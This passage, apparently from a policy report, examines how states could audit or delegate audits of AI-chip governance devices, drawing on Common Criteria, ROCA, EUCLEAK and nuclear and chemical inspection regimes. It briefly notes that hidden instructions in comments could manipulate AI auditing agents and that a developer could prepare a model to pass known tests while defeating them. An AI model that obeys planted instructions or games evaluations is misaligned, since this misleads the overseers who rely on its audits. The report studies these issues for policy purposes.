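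A team without the best model could partly compensate by running a weaker one repeatedly. Of the 25 issues that MacDonald and colleagues could match by location across five runs with Flash, 16 appeared in only one. They note that a project unable to share its code could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. A state could do the same to avoid sending its audit to a foreign company or relying on a foreign model that might overlook certain flaws.

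The tool is less reliable against a dishonest designer. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments. A state auditing a rival's firmware could not assume that. The agents also learn from the project's documents which strange-looking code is intentional. OpenTitan, for instance, stores true and false as two unusual numbers so that an attacker who flips a single bit cannot turn one into the other. A designer could describe a planted weakness as a similar safeguard, and the agents might accept the explanation.

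The 34 known flaws came from the project's normal repairs, so the results are weak evidence of whether the agents would find flaws that a skilled designer has disguised. The agents also work only on code, circuit descriptions and simulators. They could shorten a new team's work on firmware and design, but the team would still need a laboratory to check the finished chip.

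## When can a state rely on an audit done by someone else?

Most states lack their own laboratories and factory experts, so they will have to accept some governance devices based on someone else's audit. This kind of delegated trust is already common. Many governments issue passports with a chip that their own engineers have never examined, relying on a certificate from a foreign laboratory.

The argument for delegated trust has five premises:

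1. The auditor is good enough to find the flaws that worry the relying state.
2. The auditor had full access to the firmware, the design and finished chips.
3. The relying state received the same firmware and chips that the auditor tested.
4. The auditor reports honestly what it found and what it could not test.
5. Somebody would find out if the auditor lied or missed something serious.

An audit that finds no problems gives a state little assurance unless the state is confident that the auditor was competent, had enough access, reported honestly and tested the right devices. Suppose a state is 90% sure of each of these four conditions and its doubts about them are unrelated. It should then be only about 66% sure that all four hold. The risk of exposure matters mainly because it gives the auditor a reason to be careful and honest.

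### What a relying state can check about an auditor

Testing an auditor takes less skill than doing the audit. A government with a small firmware team could copy the published code of a security chip, plant flaws in it and pay the auditor to find them, much as the Bochum team blind-tested its own method. The government would need to plant many flaws, because an auditor that found seven out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test would also include only the kinds of flaw that the government's own engineers could invent, and a major intelligence agency could probably invent better ones.

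A relying state can more easily check what the auditor had access to, by asking for a list of everything the auditor received and everything it requested but did not get. Such a list would have shown that Britain's favourable verdict on Huawei in 2016 rested on incomplete source code. AI companies also restrict access. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that they generally let outside evaluators question a model but not inspect its training data or internal settings. He thinks confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to run code on data without revealing the data, could make companies willing to allow much deeper access. But the technology was designed for commercial use, and Harack doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

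The relying state has the most influence over whether the auditor tests the right devices. It can pick chips at random from its own deliveries, seal them and send some to each of two laboratories. If the builds are reproducible, its firmware team can also confirm that its chips run the code the auditor read. This is a good use of a small team, because it makes a foreign audit of published code apply to the state's own data centres. The main obstacle is again that a foreign cloud company may own the chips.

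Honesty is much harder to check, especially when the auditor reports no problems. An auditor that finds a flaw can publish a demonstration for other engineers to repeat, so a state can learn from a flaw report even if a hostile government wrote it. Nobody can demonstrate the absence of a flaw in the same way. An auditor can at best describe its tests in detail, and it may have reasons not to. Harack notes that a developer who knew the tests for an AI model in advance could prepare the model to pass them while defeating their purpose, so the tester might need to keep them secret. Outsiders would then struggle to judge how thorough the tester had been.

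A dishonest auditor is more likely to be exposed if many others are also looking for flaws. Aarne and Petrie expect states that depend on flexHEG devices to have their intelligence agencies look for attempts to subvert the system, and probably to report what they find to the international body that oversees the devices, as agencies have reported undeclared nuclear sites to the IAEA. That seems likely when a rival is cheating, but less likely when the agency could exploit the flaw itself. For decades, governments around the world bought rigged cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that American and West German intelligence secretly owned.

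### The Common Criteria arrangement

Since the late 1990s, governments have had a formal system for relying on evaluations of IT products done by others, based on an international standard called the Common Criteria. A manufacturer writes down what its product protects and which attacks it should resist, and a licensed laboratory tests those claims. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member states accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the tests in each country.

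The Common Criteria website lists 36 members. Eighteen of them issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Malaysia and Singapore. The other 18, including Indonesia, Israel and the United Kingdom, accept certificates but do not issue them. China and Russia are not members, and neither are Thailand and Brazil, which are both now under American export licensing.

The five newest members, Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus, all joined as states that accept certificates but cannot issue them, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A state can later gain the right to issue certificates, as Poland did in February 2023 after joining on the same terms in December 2018.

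Some states have stopped issuing certificates and now only accept those issued by others. New Zealand stopped in 2021. Britain stopped in 2019 because its National Cyber Security Centre thought that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and because British companies and buyers showed little interest in certificates. British analysts were still examining Huawei's products at the time, so a state that only accepts certificates may still be able to conduct audits itself.

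The arrangement also limits how much its members must rely on each other's audits. The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members normally recognize each other's certificates only up to level 2 and treat higher ones as level 2. Recognition can extend to level 4 if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that international experts have agreed on for that type of product.

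If a foreign laboratory examined a guarantee processor at level 6 and no profile existed for such devices, Indonesia would only have to recognise the result as a level 2 test. Laboratories do not have to read source code until level 4. Indonesia could still read the public report and give the result more weight. The 36 governments mostly cooperate with one another, yet they will not promise to accept each other's deepest audits, so rivals in an AI treaty are unlikely to promise more.

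The European Union goes further. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and every member state must recognise certificates at both. The older national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, so the EUCC is now the only such scheme with mutual recognition across the EU. EU members can accept deeper audits from one another partly because they share laws, courts and supervisors, which the parties to an AI treaty would not.

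The manufacturer usually pays for the evaluation. *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish evaluation company Combitech, shows that the Japanese printer maker Kyocera sponsored the evaluation of its own printers, and the defence company Saab sponsored the evaluation of its own information gateway. Combitech's laboratory evaluated the gateway, and Combitech belongs to Saab. Atsec's certification body has approved two laboratories that also belong to atsec. Accreditation rules require certifiers and laboratories to be impartial, and these links are not evidence of poor work. But a state relying on the audit would want to know about them, and it could avoid the problem by paying for its own audit.

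The manufacturer also decides which claims the laboratory will test, unless a profile sets them. A certificate for a guarantee processor might not cover a hidden off-switch if the manufacturer never listed unauthorised shutdown among the threats. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page recommends buying certified products because the tests are independent and reduce risk, but it explains that a certificate is not a government endorsement or warranty.

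### Two flaws that the evaluators missed

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners revealed a flaw, now known as ROCA, in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips created RSA keys, which are secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind them. Infineon's code should have chosen these primes at random. Instead, every prime had the form

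$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where *M* was a fixed number and only *k* and *a* varied. This left an attacker with far fewer possibilities to search. Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, estimates that breaking a properly random 2,048-bit key would take one processor over six million billion years, compared with 140 years for one of Infineon's keys. An attacker who rented a thousand processors could do it in about seven weeks.

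Svenda, one of the discoverers, estimates that the flaw affected between one and two billion chips. They included 25% to 30% of the world's trusted platform modules, which protect encryption keys in many computers. Austria, Estonia, Slovakia and Spain were among the countries affected. In Estonia, the flaw was in about 750,000 identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and vote online. The government suspended the cards' digital certificates in November 2017 until their holders updated them.

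The flaw had been in certified chips since at least 2012 and went unnoticed for about five years. Some of the chips had level 5 Common Criteria certificates, and others were certified under the American standard FIPS 140-2. Estonia has one of the world's most digital governments, but it learned about the flaw from foreign academics.

The researchers found the flaw by collecting keys from 16 kinds of smart card and 22 software libraries and looking for patterns, without reading Infineon's source code or photographing a chip. Anyone who knew the pattern could tell from a card's public key alone whether the card was affected. Estonia already had the public keys of all its cards, so it could have run a similar statistical test with a few mathematicians. A relying state could do the same with the keys and signatures that governance devices produce, although this would reveal only flaws that leave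 a pattern in them.

In 2024 the security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's code, which affects a different signing method, ECDSA. One step in the calculation takes slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. An attacker can record the chip's electromagnetic signals by holding a probe close to it for a few minutes, then work out the secret key from the timing. NinjaLab learned how the code worked by studying a smart card with a similar chip, on which it could run its own programs.

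NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 were vulnerable. According to NinjaLab, so were all Infineon security chips that ran the company's cryptographic library, including its trusted platform modules. Such chips are also in electronic passports and cars, but NinjaLab had not tested the attack on those. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

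The attack takes expensive equipment, special software and physical access to the device, but a treaty partner could have all three. If a guarantee processor had used Infineon's code, its owner might have copied the key that signs its reports and used it to sign false ones. A secure enclosure could have prevented this only by keeping the probe too far away or by erasing the key before it was copied.

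NinjaLab's finding was also easy for specialists to confirm. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to reproduce the attack and did so. A government without a laboratory could hire such a firm to check a published flaw that affected its own devices.

Certification slowed the repair. When NinjaLab published its results, Infineon had a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed an evaluation. Customers had to choose between certified code with a known flaw and repaired code without a certificate. Germany's cyber-security office, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for Infineon modules with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The BSI also said that German identity cards were not vulnerable.

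Common Criteria certificates apply to particular versions of a product and can stay valid for up to five years. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database lists electronic passport software with a French certificate valid from June 2026 to June 2031. Auditors would have to work much faster to keep up with a guarantee processor that is updated every three months.

### How much do extra auditors help?

About 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK. If they had been independent and each had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than one in 4,000. So probably either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding it, or many of them failed for the same reason. A laboratory evaluating a passport, for instance, normally relies on an earlier evaluation of its chip, so one mistake can carry over into many certificates.

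A relying state that wants several opinions therefore has to ask how independent the auditors are. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose three auditors each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7%. Now suppose that 10% of the time something makes all three fail together, such as a manufacturer giving them the same incomplete files. The rest of the time they still miss the flaw independently, 30% of the time each. The chance that all three miss it becomes

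$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.124,$$

or about 12%. Two truly independent auditors would do better, since both would miss the flaw only 9% of the time.

Extra auditors also raise more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly rejects 5% of good devices, and any one can veto a device, together they will reject about 14% of good devices ($1 - 0.95^3$).

| Number of auditors | All miss the flaw, independent | All miss the flaw, with a 10% shared cause | At least one rejects a good device |
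|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 23% |

While the shared cause remains, adding auditors cannot bring the chance of missing the flaw below 10%, and it keeps increasing false alarms. The relying state would do better to remove the shared cause. It could choose auditors who use different methods and have different employers, and make sure each gets its files and devices separately.

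If three auditors had to approve a firmware update every three months, a 14% chance of a false alarm on each update would give a 46% chance of at least one wrongful veto in a year. If chips stop without a current update, that could shut down data centres that have nothing wrong with them. Requiring two auditors to agree before blocking an update would cut the false-alarm rate to under 1%. But even if the auditors' mistakes were unrelated, a flawed update would then get through about 22% of the time instead of 2.7%. It might be better to let one auditor delay an update for a few weeks while the others repeat the test it failed, and to let chips keep running the old version in the meantime.

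### When rival powers have approved the same device

If the United States and China each take a governance device apart, find nothing wrong and agree to use it, a third state might conclude that it can trust the device too. Both countries have excellent laboratories and every reason to look for the other's tricks. Aarne and Petrie make a version of this argument for devices with duplicate processors, assuming the two blocs do not collude.

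This would be much better evidence than an ordinary certificate, because each power would be risking its own security on the result. The evidence would be stronger still if both powers used the same device in their own data centres, not a special version for export. But each power would look mainly for flaws that might harm it, and the third state might worry about different flaws.

Two powers that each audit a device would find it hard to keep collusion secret, since either could embarrass the other by revealing it. But they might cooperate openly. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons and barred most other states from acquiring any. Two AI powers could likewise agree on a device that lets them jointly switch off other states' chips. The device would pass both powers' audits,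 because the off-switch would be part of the published design.

The rivals could also miss the same flaws. Their laboratories read the same research and use some of the same kinds of equipment, so neither would find a flaw that no known method can detect. Still, these laboratories probably have less in common than two European laboratories that a manufacturer has hired to test its chip.

Both powers might also find the same flaw and keep it secret without any agreement between them. Each might be able to protect its own data centres, for example by filtering the network traffic that would trigger the flaw, and hope to use it against everyone else. A third state would see two clean reports, just as it would if there were no flaw. This possibility is hardest to rule out when the flaw is easy to protect against, because a power that could not protect itself would want the flaw repaired.

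Other flaws would harm only third states, and the United States and China might not regard them as flaws. A device might stop working if it loses contact with approval servers in those two countries. This would pose little risk to either power, but a break in undersea cables could leave the Philippines without working accelerators. The device might also report to both powers how busy every data centre is. They might consider this a fair exchange, but a third state would give up the information and get nothing back.

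Harack is more hopeful about what verification could do for states that import AI. He thinks they could buy AI services with strong guarantees, such as proof that the service cannot keep their data, and that users could rely on the oversight of competent verifiers. For agreements between great powers, he proposes code that all sides can inspect and a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Importing states would benefit if the powers included the guarantees those states need. But two powers with large intelligence agencies might prefer to leave out a promise not to keep foreign customers' data.

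A state worried about such flaws could look for an auditor that they would also harm. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI systems, technically capable middle powers can certify them and mediate. Her examples are South Korea, Singapore and India, all of which issue Common Criteria certificates. Singapore hosts many foreign accelerators, so it has its own reasons to look for a hidden off-switch.

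But Tran also describes how these states delay commitments and keep their positions vague to stay on good terms with both powers. An auditor in that position might be tempted to soften or postpone a finding that would anger Washington or Beijing. A state that pays for an audit could set a publication date in the contract, before anyone knows the result. If the date passed without a report, the state would know something was wrong.

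## Could one international body audit on behalf of all states?

A small state that hires its own auditor has to worry that the auditor will be reluctant to anger Washington or Beijing. An international body would answer to all its members, and rival powers within it would watch each other. Several proposals for governing AI chips include such a body or allow for one. They are clearer about what it should check than about how a member with no chip engineers could judge its findings.

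### What the proposals ask of it

Aarne and Petrie would give the body the most work. It would quickly adopt a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, then agree on a permanent flexHEG design and oversee production. It would also keep a registry of devices, other AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chip-making machines, and have inspectors check randomly chosen entries. At a data centre, they would check that the registered owner still had each device and that nobody had tampered with it. At a factory, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. The body would also decide which chips count as relevant to AI.

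Representatives of the member states would staff or monitor the international body, or each "key member state" would do the oversight itself, or both. A state with no experts to send would have no obvious role in the checks.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They think one is most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated joint procedures. As an alternative, they describe an international body that judges national regulators instead of inspecting companies itself, as happens in civil aviation. States could also send experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect the states doing the checking to prefer direct inspection, which gives better information,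 and the states under inspection to prefer their own regulators, who can protect secrets. A national regulator would be one more auditor that a relying state could not check.

Their main proposal is a neutral data centre, run by a third state or an international institution, where rivals can test each other's claims on hardware that both have verified. Without building anything new, a regulator with few resources could have companies use the same system to show that they obey its domestic rules. This is the most practical help for weaker states in any of these proposals, but those states would still have to trust hardware that others had verified.

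The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggested in its 2025 brief that developers notify their government or "a designated international body" before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. The board also thinks rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software to be confident they contain no secret backdoors, but it does not say who would conduct the audits and offers no help to members with little expertise. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether hardware could verify claims between states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

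*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include inspections of chip factories, where inspectors need the rarest skills.

### Nuclear inspectors and the states that equip them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA says it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, with more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. The agency has a few hundred inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of somewhat over €150 million a year. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps the agency's regular budget flat in nominal terms,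 despite rising demand for its services.

A state needs no nuclear expertise to benefit from this work, because the agency publishes its overall conclusions. The agency also helps members build expertise, though mostly in medicine, farming and energy rather than inspection. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of states that works on nuclear diplomacy, 146 members have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation, including 35 of the least developed countries. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran is in dispute with the inspectors, but developing countries have made the same complaint for decades.

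The IAEA's inspectorate depends on its strongest members. The regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new capabilities "depends heavily" on extra money and help in kind, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Members provide much of this through national support programmes. Britain's programme contributed over £5 million across more than 35 tasks between 2021 and 2024, according to UKNNL (2026), the British laboratory that runs it.

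Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect traces of uranium and plutonium. The agency analyses some samples in its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends others to a network of national laboratories, mostly in states with large nuclear industries. It removes the labels first, so a laboratory does not know which country a sample came from. A chip-auditing body could also hide where devices came from by mixing those of many customers before sending them out.

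The IAEA cannot control what intelligence it receives, or when. Aarne and Petrie cite the reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in September 2007 as a case where intelligence agencies helped identify an undeclared site. But the United States briefed the IAEA only in April 2008, and Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived that June. A chip body might likewise learn about a backdoor only after the intelligence agency that found it had finished using the information.

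Inspectors' access also depends on the host state. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, according to its Director General's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the IAEA inspects only selected sites. If a chip treaty copied this arrangement, inspectors would have the least access to the states with the most AI chips.

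### Chemical laboratories that must pass a test every year

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 members. When its inspectors collect a sample that may contain a banned chemical, they send it to at least two independent laboratories. Only "designated" laboratories can do this work, and there are between 20 and 30 of them in roughly 20 countries. They include Porton Down in Britain, Spiez in Switzerland and others in China, India, Russia, Singapore and the United States. Africa and Latin America had no designated laboratories for most of the organisation's history.

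A laboratory qualifies by passing regular proficiency tests. It receives samples containing unknown chemicals at low concentrations and has 15 days to identify them. To keep its status, it needs at least two A grades and a B in its last three tests. A laboratory fails a test if it reports a chemical that is not in the samples.

A chip body could use the same kind of test to deal with unequal skills. Any state could enter a laboratory in the tests, and a small state could choose auditors by their scores instead of their reputations. Tests for chips would cost more to prepare, but the body could alter the layout instead of the silicon, as the Bochum researchers did, and use one batch of chips for many tests. Someone would still have to invent the alterations, and intelligence agencies and large chip companies employ the people who are best at that.

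The OPCW also adds control samples to real ones to catch careless or dishonest laboratories. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Russia's foreign minister then announced that the Spiez laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample. A state can therefore misuse an audit's safeguards to discredit it, and a government with no chemists would have had trouble telling who was right.

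Wealthier members have helped pay to train analysts from developing countries. More than 50 countries contributed to the OPCW laboratory and training centre near The Hague, which opened in 2023. But skills in detecting nerve agents stay useful for many years, whereas chip laboratories would have to relearn part of their work with each new process node.

### Test-ban data that every member receives

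The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. The organisation sends members the raw recordings and its own analysis, but it does not declare that an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to members.

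More than 100 members have a national data centre to receive the recordings. Fewer can analyse them without help, though the number is hard to establish. Some centres have only a few staff and rely mainly on the organisation's bulletins. The organisation gives members analysis software, lends or donates computers and trains their staff.

A state with a few good seismologists can use these data to challenge a superpower's account of an explosion, and university seismologists elsewhere can check both accounts with their own instruments. Chips have no equivalent of the independent seismometer, so a member state that received only a file of measurements from a chip factory would have no other source to compare it with.

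### Where would a chip inspectorate find its staff?

Aarne and Petrie suggest that every production site should have one observer from each major bloc at all times. If there were ten sites and three blocs, the body would have to fill 30 posts. At three shifts a day, that is 32,850 shifts a year, more than twice the number of days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. If each person worked 220 shifts a year, the body would need about 150 observers, plus staff to read firmware and photograph chips.

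An international body could afford to pay 150 people, but to audit a leading-edge factory it would have to recruit mostly from TSMC, Samsung, Intel and their suppliers. Former employees usually owe their old firms confidentiality and may hope to work for them again. Many recruits would also come from the same few countries as the factories.

Staff on loan from governments may remain loyal to them. In the 1990s, governments lent experts to the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the commission's inspections to spy on Iraqi communications. The commission that replaced it employed its inspectors directly. A chip auditing body would have good reason to do the same, though its employees could also stay loyal to their home governments.

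The OPCW limits most staff to seven years of service. An organisation with such a rule loses experienced people, but the rule would suit a relying state, which could send an engineer to the auditing body and get back someone with seven years' practice.

Other jobs are much easier to fill. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without knowing how to build a chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often substitute for technical checks that are not ready yet. Indonesia or Brazil could train such inspectors within a few years. Harack and colleagues warn that there are too many chips to inspect them all repeatedly. They propose that inspectors check each data centre's hardware in detail once, then return for random visits, after repairs or when another state asks. None of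 this would reveal a hidden function inside a chip, which is the main worry of members without chip expertise, so those members would be doing the work that is least useful for detecting what worries them most.

### Getting into the factories

Harack and colleagues expect leading chip designers, foundries and their governments to strongly resist joint inspections because inspectors could learn trade secrets. They know of no procedure that would let rivals verify leading-edge production without exposing those secrets, although such a procedure might allow very efficient verification.

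Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with the centrifuges that enrich uranium, whose design is both a commercial and a military secret. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries that had the technology or were developing it worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, and operators could hide sensitive parts from view. The inspectors wanted to know whether a plant was making highly enriched uranium, which they could check from the pipework and samples. A hidden function in a chip, however, could be in the details that a manufacturer would want to cover.

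Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, also could not easily join. It is not a member of the UN, the IAEA or the OPCW, and China would object to its joining a new body as a state. The IAEA nevertheless inspects Taiwan's reactors under an agreement that includes the United States. A chip body might use a similar agreement if China accepted a special role for the United States in Taiwan.

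Making guarantee processors on a mature node would avoid much of this, because the secrets are older and a member state could build a plant designed for inspection. Inspectors still could not inspect the accelerators themselves.

Host states usually have a say over which inspectors they admit. Under IAEA agreements, a state can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones, about a third of the agency's core group there. A chip body would be more vulnerable to such refusals because so few people are qualified. If it had 20 people who understood leading-edge production and a host could refuse anyone from a rival country, it might have only inspectors from the host and its allies left. The treaty could let hosts reject individuals but require them to accept a minimum number of qualified people from each bloc.

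### Votes, vetoes and keys

The IAEA's 35-member board and a conference of all its members together set its programme and budget. The three organisations have different rules for inspections that the host does not want.

| Organisation | Council | Rule for an inspection the host opposes |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 35 states | The board can demand access by a majority vote, but the host can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993 |
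| OPCW | 41 states | Another member can request it, and it goes ahead unless 31 council members vote against it within 12 hours |
| CTBTO, once its treaty is in force | 51 states | It goes ahead only if 30 council members vote for it |

Under the OPCW's rule, 11 states can let an inspection proceed by declining to vote against it, while under the test-ban rule 22 states can stop one by declining to support it. A chip body with the OPCW's rule would protect a small state's request from a hostile majority. But no member asked for such an inspection in the OPCW's first 25 years, perhaps partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. Harack and colleagues also warn that states could use these requests to get into sites for unrelated reasons.

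Aarne and Petrie concede that the devices could not stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without flexHEG protections, so the powers would have to keep renegotiating which chips need them. Malaysia and Brazil could vote on that threshold, but the agreement would last only as long as the chip-making states accepted it.

Members would also have to decide who approves firmware. The body could hold one of the *n* keys and sign only on its members' instructions, giving small states a share in a decision they could not otherwise influence. The IAEA's board usually meets about five times a year. If updates came every three months, the members could not debate each one properly, and in practice the body's technical staff would decide. Harack and colleagues add that if every key is necessary, destroying the site holding any one of them would prevent all future approvals. A body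 that held an essential key would therefore need backups of it in several countries.

### What members could see and retest

The IAEA keeps most of its inspection data confidential, while the test-ban organisation shares its recordings with every member. A chip body could combine the two approaches. It could publish nearly everything about the shared devices, because their design is already public. Data centres hold commercial and military secrets, so it would have to keep most of its findings there confidential.

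The microscope images of the devices would be especially useful, because a state with a few chip engineers but no imaging laboratory could compare them with the published layout itself. More states could do that than could take the images. The images would also show the foundry's component designs. OpenTitan's suppliers do not allow it to publish such designs, so the treaty would need a foundry willing to release them. Members would also have to believe that the images came from the sampled chips, so the body could have laboratories in rival blocs photograph chips from the same batch and publish both sets.

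The right to retest would matter as much as the data. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can keep part of any sample inspectors take. A chip treaty could likewise let any member draw a random device from the sampling pool and send it to a laboratory of its choice. Even if only a few members did so, the body's own laboratories would not know which of their results would be checked.

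Under these rules, a relying state would have good evidence about whether the shared devices had hidden functions. It would have much weaker evidence about whether the United States or China was cheating in its own data centres, because it would see only the body's conclusions.

### Would it be worth building?

The body could carry out audits that no small state could afford alone. If 20 laboratories, slightly fewer than in the OPCW's network, each examined one chip a week for 50 weeks, they would examine 1,000 chips a year. That would meet the one-in-a-thousand sampling rate that Aarne and Petrie suggest for a production run of a million.

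An international body could also test for threats that the great powers would leave out. If members voted on the list of threats, the Philippines could add a shutdown caused by broken undersea cables without having to run the test itself. This may be the best reason for small states to want such a body, because they could contribute without chip expertise as long as they understood what would hurt them.

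The body's strongest members would still supply most of its money, experts, laboratories and intelligence. They might be able to protect a secret without falsifying any report, by lending their best people to other projects or delaying a piece of equipment so that the body's tests missed things. An undetected flaw would then affect every state that relied on the body, and the body's approval might discourage some of those states from checking for themselves. Having both the United States and China as members would not protect the others against a flaw that harms neither power.

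Time is another obstacle. The hardware a multilateral treaty would need is still years away, and Ansari notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. The paper recommends starting with domestic rules and then bilateral agreements. It also points out that border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive. Chips are not, so a chip body would depend more on records and cooperation.

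A small office could start some of the work much sooner. It could rebuild and review the published firmware of projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, run proficiency tests, and train engineers from states with little experience. It would not need access to any factory, and before any treaty depended on a test result, it would find out whether rival states can agree on one.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any intergovernmental process had taken up hardware verification. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but both cover only non-military uses, and the panel summarises research and has no power to inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief gives the views of independent scientists and does not address the political obstacles. The major AI developers directed their July 2026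 request for work on verification tools to the American government. The nearest thing to international inspection of AI chips was probably the US export bureau's audits of foreign data-centre companies, but the auditors report to Washington.

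## Could smaller groups of states pool their experts?

States with only a few chip engineers each could share them without waiting for a global organisation. They could run a regional laboratory, keep a joint team of experts, design a device together, or hold public contests to attack one. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of a joint institution can usually see enough of its work to know that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. Governments have tried most of these arrangements before, mainly in nuclear arms control and cryptography.

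### Designing an instrument together

In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working together on how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors cannot examine the warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids passing on weapon secrets. They need an instrument, called an information barrier, that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether the declared material is inside, with a green or red light.

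Both countries had to be confident about what was inside the instrument, because its coloured light shows nothing about how it works. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), they agreed on one design and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then check the one it had removed. In June 2009 the two countries tested both prototypes at a mock weapons plant in Norway, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, which reduced the risk of passing on secrets and let each side see the other's difficulties.

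By 2012 the instrument could measure real plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests at a nuclear site in Scotland, after which the team improved the instrument's accuracy. The team also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions, to find out which version was easier to check. The two countries still called the instrument a research tool and warned that using it in real inspections would be difficult.

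Norway's experts needed to understand radiation and electronics, but not bombs. Similarly, a state with good firmware engineers but no chip factory could contribute to a guarantee processor.

But understanding the instrument was not enough. In December 2010 the Norwegians played the inspectors in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the weapon containers were made. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process and could not rule out that the hosts could fool the detector. Similarly, a state that helped design a guarantee processor might know very little about the accelerator next to it.

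Aarne and Petrie think a patient, open design process could produce much more secure chips than the commercial process does, because manufacturers rush new chips to market and buyers have trouble judging their security. They expect the participants to settle on choices that do not worry any "major participant". A small state's objections might therefore have little influence unless the rules gave it a vote.

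### A standing group of experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, at Sweden's suggestion, to work out how states could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Governments sent seismologists, who worked on the technical problem while the diplomats were still far from a treaty. The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In 1991, 34 countries exchanged more of the recordings themselves. About 60 countries joined the last trial, which began in 1995. The test-ban treaty opened for signature the following year, and its monitoring network grew out of that trial.

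The seismologists could therefore give the negotiators a working prototype. Swedish scientists chaired the group throughout, although Sweden had no nuclear weapons. But the data centre for the last trial was near Washington, so the United States gained much of the experience of running it.

A similar group for chips could send the same security processor to laboratories in several countries and compare their images. Few countries have a laboratory that can photograph a chip, however, whereas any country could contribute recordings from its own seismometers to the seismologists' group.

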